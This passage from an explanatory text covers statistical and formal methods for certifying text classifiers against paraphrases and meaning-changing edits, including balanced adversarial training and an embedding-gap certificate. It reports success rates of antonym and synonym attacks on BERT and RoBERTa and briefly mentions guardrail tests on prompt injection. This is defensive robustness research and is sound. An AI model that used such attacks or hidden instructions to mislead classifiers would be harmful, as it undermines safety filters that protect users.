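Dividing the allowance by N is called the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of the N limits is wrong is then at most N × δ/N = δ, so the developer may pick whichever surviving candidate looks best.

The same steps work for ten cut-offs of a similarity filter. The upper limit for each cut-off uses only the audited rewrites that the filter keeps at that cut-off, with an error allowance of 0.5% instead of 5%.

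Suppose annotators label 1,000 rewrites from different sources and the developer wants at most 5% of the kept rewrites to be invalid. The table shows four of the ten cut-offs, with invented counts.

| Cut-off | Rewrites kept | Invalid | Upper limit for a single cut-off fixed in advance | Upper limit corrected for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 750 | 40 | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.70 | 600 | 20 | 4.8% | 5.7% |
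| 0.80 | 450 | 10 | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 220 | 2 | 2.8% | 4.1% |

Without the correction, the developer would choose 0.70. With it, the best choice of these four is 0.80, which keeps a quarter fewer rewrites. If a cut-off leaves no invalid rewrites in the sample, the correction raises the number needed to claim 5% from 59 to 104, and the number needed to claim 1% from 299 to 528. (These limits apply to the pool of kept rewrites, so sources that keep more of their rewrites count for more.)

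Cut-offs have a natural order, so the developer can test them in sequence, starting with the strictest, using the full 5% allowance for each and stopping at the first failure. The first cut-off that truly exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, and later ones are tested only if it passes. In the example, this method would reach 0.70 if none of the six cut-offs left out of the table fails earlier. The developer has to fix the order in advance and start with a cut-off that keeps enough rewrites to pass.

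Neither method lets the developer read the mistakes, design an eleventh filter and test it on the same sample. The guardrail paper has a second procedure for that, which lets a search learn from the labelled data repeatedly, but only through a program that gives restricted answers and stops when it can no longer guarantee the result. In 12 tests on prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), this procedure found an acceptable prompt every time, while the fixed list failed in 4. For a filter, though, running a new audit is simpler than using this procedure.

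Even when a filter passes, the limit applies only to its average rate of invalid rewrites, so it gives no protection against people who search the filtered set for the worst rewrite.

### Requiring the label to change

A classifier that labels every text positive keeps its label on any set, filtered or not. A two-sided specification rules this classifier out. Let S⁺(x) contain rewrites that should keep the label of x, and S⁻(x) edits that should change it. The classifier has to satisfy both conditions:

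$$f(x') = f(x) \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ in } S^{+}(x), \qquad f(x'') \ne f(x) \ \text{ for every } x'' \text{ in } S^{-}(x).$$

For the running example, S⁻(x) could contain "i really like too chat to a human. is she one?", which asks about somebody else, and Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation. Rewrites that annotators reject in an audit can go straight into S⁻(x), because people have already confirmed that the label changes. A generator that negates sentences by design, such as Polyjuice, is a good source of edits for S⁻(x) but not for S⁺(x).

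If both sets are short lists, the developer can prove both conditions by running the classifier on every member. With more than two labels, the second condition should specify the new label. Otherwise, a system that grades medical risk could pass by changing its label from "serious" to "non-serious" after an edit that made the query "critical".

The second set, S⁻(x), also needs an audit. If one of its edits doesn't change the correct label, the specification requires a wrong answer, just as it does when S⁺(x) has an invalid member. The two conditions can also conflict when the specification uses a box around S⁺(x) in embedding space. If an edit from S⁻(x) falls inside that box, no classifier can satisfy both conditions, because the whole box must have one label.

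Chen and colleagues built a two-sided requirement into training, which they call balanced adversarial training. For each text x, a program makes one version x₊ with synonyms and one version x₋ with an antonym. In the more successful of two variants, training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_+) + m - d(x, x_-)\big),$$

where d is the distance between two texts in the classifier's internal representation. The penalty disappears only when the antonym version is farther from the source than the synonym version by at least the margin m.

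The method reduced obstinate errors, in which a model keeps its answer despite a real change in meaning. Antonym attacks on BERT succeeded 34% of the time on inference, compared with 57% after conventional training and 63% after SAFER. On duplicate-question detection, they succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% and 50%. Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by less than one point.

However, balanced training protected less well against synonym attacks than SAFER did. On the inference task, the attack succeeded against BERT 26% of the time after balanced training, compared with 37% after conventional training and 11% after SAFER. For RoBERTa on duplicate questions, balanced training lowered the rate only from 19% to 17%, while SAFER lowered it to 5%.

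These results come with no certificate, and antonym attacks still succeeded between 13% and 34% of the time. Training and the attack used the same kind of WordNet antonyms, so the figures may overstate how well the classifier handles other changes of meaning. The penalty moves the altered text away from the source but does not specify its new label. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with pairs of sentences because a single antonym is likely to change the label there. They also tried toxic comment detection but left it out of their comparison because adding toxic words defeated the available models almost every time.

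### Measuring the gap between the two kinds of edit

Koomullil puts both kinds of edit into a certificate, but the certificate concerns embeddings. The developer declares a finite list G₊ of meaning-preserving edits and a finite list G₋ of meaning-changing ones. If E(x) is the embedding of x, the certificate records

$$R_+^2 = \max_{x' \in G_+} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert^2, \qquad R_-^2 = \min_{x'' \in G_-} \lVert E(x'') - E(x) \rVert^2,$$

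and the gap R₋² − R₊². If the gap is positive, every listed change of meaning lies farther from the source than every listed paraphrase. An embedding model that gave all texts the same vector would be perfectly stable under paraphrase, but its gap would be zero.

A positive gap means the complete separation described earlier. Koomullil found it for 20% to 30% of short questions and 98% to 100% of long paragraphs, depending on the embedding model. With the stronger model, the median gap was −0.07 for the questions and +0.39 for the paragraphs. There were only 64 paragraphs, so the true rates for such texts could be as low as 92% with one model and 94% with the other.

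For the short questions, the result depended heavily on which edits the lists contained. The table gives the stronger model's results for some combinations.

| Meaning-preserving edits | Meaning-changing edits | Questions with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals and punctuation | A different person, place or thing | 97% |
| Synonyms | A different person, place or thing | 91% |
| Spacing, capitals and punctuation | Negation | 87% |
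| Free paraphrase | A different person, place or thing | 85% |
| Free paraphrase | One changed attribute, such as a date | 45% |

Koomullil made this breakdown after seeing the main result and treats it as a source of hypotheses. It suggests that developers can often get a positive gap by declaring narrower lists, but as with a strict filter, the certificate then leaves out freer paraphrases.

The theorem behind the certificate limits how far a paraphrase can move a similarity score. For any document embedding d of length 1 and any listed paraphrase x',

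$$\big| E(x) \cdot d - E(x') \cdot d \big| \le R_+ .$$

If a classifier assigned labels by comparing such a score with a threshold, and the source's score were more than R₊ from that threshold, every listed paraphrase would keep the source's label. The theorem does not guarantee that the edits in the second list change the label, even when the gap is positive, because a meaning-changing edit can lie far from the source and still fall on the same side of the threshold.

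In Koomullil's tests on short questions, the bound was also a poor predictor of which paraphrases would change the search results. A paraphrase changed the ten best-matching documents in 81% to 85% of cases.

The software proof checker Lean verifies the certificate's arithmetic, but not that the edits on the two lists really preserve or change the meaning. The certificate assumes this under the name ParaphraseOracle, and Koomullil says mathematics cannot prove it. The tests supported the assumption with a panel of three language models, which agreed unanimously on 95% of the edits they judged. Human labels could provide better evidence, but only for the edits on the lists. Adding an edit to either list can shrink the gap but never widen it, so a gap that is positive for 25 paraphrases and 15 changes of meaning may become negative with one more edit.
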